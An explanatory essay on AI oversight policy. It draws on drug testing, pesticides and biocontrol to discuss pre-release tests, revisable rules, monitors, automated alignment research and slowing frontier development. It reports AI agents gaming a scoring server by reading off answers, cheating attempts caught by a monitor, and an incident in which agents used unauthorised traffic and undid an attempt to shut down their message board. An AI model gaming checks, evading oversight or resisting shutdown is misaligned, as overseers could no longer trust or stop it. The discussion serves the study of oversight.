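Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting existing methods. The Claude agents reached 0.97 on chat tasks after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. On tasks held back from the agents, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The held-out tasks and the production trial showed that the agents' success was far less general than the chat result suggested.

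A reserve of tests is harder to maintain than a refuge, which farmers can plant the same way every year, because AI developers need people to keep writing new tests. Published tests can end up in later models' training data, and models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic has made the scenarios in Petri, its automatic tool for auditing models, more realistic partly to make them harder to recognise as tests.

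### Testing for other harms before release

Some of this testing already happens. Under its voluntary commitments, Anthropic tests models for deception, jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and unexpected abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR run further tests.

AI developers have a great advantage over drug makers in finding rare side effects. A trial of 5,000 volunteers would almost certainly have missed the nerve disease linked to the swine flu vaccine, but a developer can run a model 300,000 times without endangering anyone. If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

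$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{300{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

This works only if the runs resemble real use and somebody is looking for the right failure. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing persuaded regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because a similar one had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and a series of fatal crashes followed. In another of their cases, a hospital program used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill patients were. Black Americans spend less on care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias.

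Safeguards for AI have had side effects too. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a hidden restriction that made its Claude Fable 5 model less useful for AI research, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Ordinary safety tests would not have counted the research it spoiled as a harm. Other side effects depend on who uses the remedy. *Position* (2026), a paper on censorship, warns that governments could use the methods that stop a model from giving dangerous answers to stop it from giving unwelcome ones. It does not call for an end to alignment research, because badly aligned models also hurt people. No test before release could settle the risk of censorship, since the method would be working as the government intended.

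### Rules that can change

Most AI rules already allow for revision. Kolt and colleagues examined four sets of them from 2023 and 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly reviews its risk framework and treats it as a living document, and the European Union can amend parts of its AI Act. But none of the four specifies what evidence would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues argue that rules which try to anticipate every case tend to fail. That is reasonable, but a rule that doesn't specify such evidence is easily changed for political reasons. President Trump revoked one of the four, an American executive order of October 2023, fifteen months after it was issued.

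A trigger does not help if the company that set it can remove it. Anthropic once pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that the company replaced this pledge with a more flexible policy, and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral promises while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Montreal Protocol became stricter over time partly because it bound nearly every producer, so no country had to give up its industry alone.

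Rosenbacke and colleagues propose stock exchanges as a model for AI oversight. When prices fall too fast, trading stops at a level that the exchange set in advance, while everyone was calm. They examined fifty such mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to act first. However, people remember the mechanisms that grew into lasting institutions, so the list cannot show how many single rules never did.

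Rules for AI would need more frequent review than rules for weedkillers. The computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow 16- to 25-fold during the two growing seasons covered by the EPA's latest approval of the weedkiller dicamba. Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for acting can weaken with time, as when a lockdown comes after a disease has spread. Collingridge's advice to wait for evidence and then correct the mistake is least useful in such cases.

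### A narrow remit and a means of removal

The vedalia beetle attacks little besides its target pest because it can live on hardly anything else. An AI monitor often uses the same general-purpose model that writes software elsewhere in the company, so only its permissions limit what it can do. Developers can let it read records and raise an alarm but not run programs or change files.

Restrictions on AI agents can fail. Anthropic gave its automated researchers a closed workspace and a server that scored their ideas. One agent was supposed to find a way to train a model to judge whether code was correct, but it noticed that it could run the code and read off the answers. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The agents at OpenAI got much further past their limits.

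A company can easily withdraw a model while it keeps the only copy, as OpenAI did within days with the flattering GPT-4o. It can't do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can keep and run a copy. Willison (2026) describes a letter from that summer which defended open models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it and warned that people could use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban. As with the cane toad, nobody can correct the mistake of releasing a harmful open model after the release.

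Even a company with the only copy has to notice the problem and decide to act. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the OpenAI case had a weakness at each stage. Engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, and the agents undid the first attempt to shut down their message board. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, so a stop eventually worked. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish who has the power to stop a system and whether anyone has used or tested that power.

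### The dispute over automated alignment research

Several of these safeguards require more work than human researchers can do at the speed AI is changing. Anthropic hopes that AI can do much of alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Kolt and colleagues likewise expect that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks, because manual checks will not keep up.

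The main evidence in favour comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and breaches of privacy. They found a fix for each, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect result on public tests. Their best methods also worked on tests that Anthropic had withheld, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

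On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six experienced human researchers. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing the results, while in one run the agents made more than 150 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is the better researcher. A trial on a more realistic model is more impressive. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's normal training, closed 72%.

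Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 was the monitor that found them, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the agents were built with the same model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but it does not assume that later models will do the same. Anthropic also screened the fixes for damage to only a limited set of abilities, and did not test whether the fixes would survive long training on other tasks.

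Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI can do useful research but doubt that it can establish whether a much more capable model is safe. They set aside the danger that the researchers themselves are scheming, and argue that honest ones could still go wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some research has clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs. Judging whether a model will behave well in the outside world does not, and people's judgements of such work contain systematic errors.
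2. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
3. The agents share weights and training data, so their errors are also more alike than those of different people.
4. Other sciences discover such errors later, by experiment. If a flawed assessment leads a company to release a dangerous model, the discovery may come too late.

In the plan they criticise, each generation of models helps to certify the next. If every assessment had an independent 2% chance of approving a dangerous model, the chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake would be

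$$0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$$

A later assessment might miss an earlier mistake because the dangerous model would be helping to write that assessment. An AI helper therefore needs nearly as much trust as the system it is meant to repair.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The August study used problems with ready-made tests, which its paper cites as a reason why Bowkis and colleagues' warning does not fully apply. Anthropic also acknowledged that its April problem was unusually suited to automation. The evidence supports using AI agents to look for fixes that people can check, but so far gives little support for letting them decide that a new model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could narrow the disagreement, such as having agents repeat completed research without having seen the results, or having one group of agents hide errors in a body of research for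 another group to find.

### Slowing development instead

The alternative to a better remedy is to reduce the source of the problem, as California did when it changed the fire test that had led manufacturers to put flame retardants in sofas. For AI, this means building more capable models more slowly so that safety work can catch up.

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the means of slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI backed the statement and expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

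Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Its central proposal is a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh's *AI* (2026) lists what Anthropic is already doing on its own.

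| | Proposed law | Anthropic now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a stronger model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | 14 days, with safety and security work exempt |
| Power to delay models | Government or licensed testers could block training and release | Training of its next model postponed from November to January at least; general release of new frontier models paused |
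| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access | Work with them has begun |

OpenAI took about two months to understand the traffic its engineers had seen in May, and Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its own incidents. A 14-day wait would have ended long before either discovery. Companies may be quicker now that they know what to look for, but a short wait is useful mainly for work that AI agents can do. Fourteen days would allow five or six runs as long as the 60 hours Sonnet 5 spent on Opus 4.8, so the value of Anthropic's wait depends heavily on automated alignment research.

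The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks both waiting periods are far too short. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days in total. By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*).

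Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Between two and six of the proposed waits would use up that lead if Chinese companies were not delayed too. Amodei proposes combining the waits with tighter export controls. American companies face a similar problem with one another, since each might prefer that all slow down but gains by carrying on. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that investors have paid for speed, and cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months.

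Other critics object to the kind of regulation. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that liability for faulty products should discipline the companies, without official approvals (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and approvals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks the incentives it creates are too weak alone. Liability works best when a victim can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. It would have done little about CFCs, because no skin cancer patient could have traced the illness to one manufacturer.

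Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller step that doesn't require anyone to slow down. Each laboratory would publish how long it takes to build a new model and how long it takes to check one. If checking takes longer, outsiders could see that development is moving faster than oversight and press for a delay. These figures would also make it easier to judge Anthropic's own waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment and the company can end at any time.
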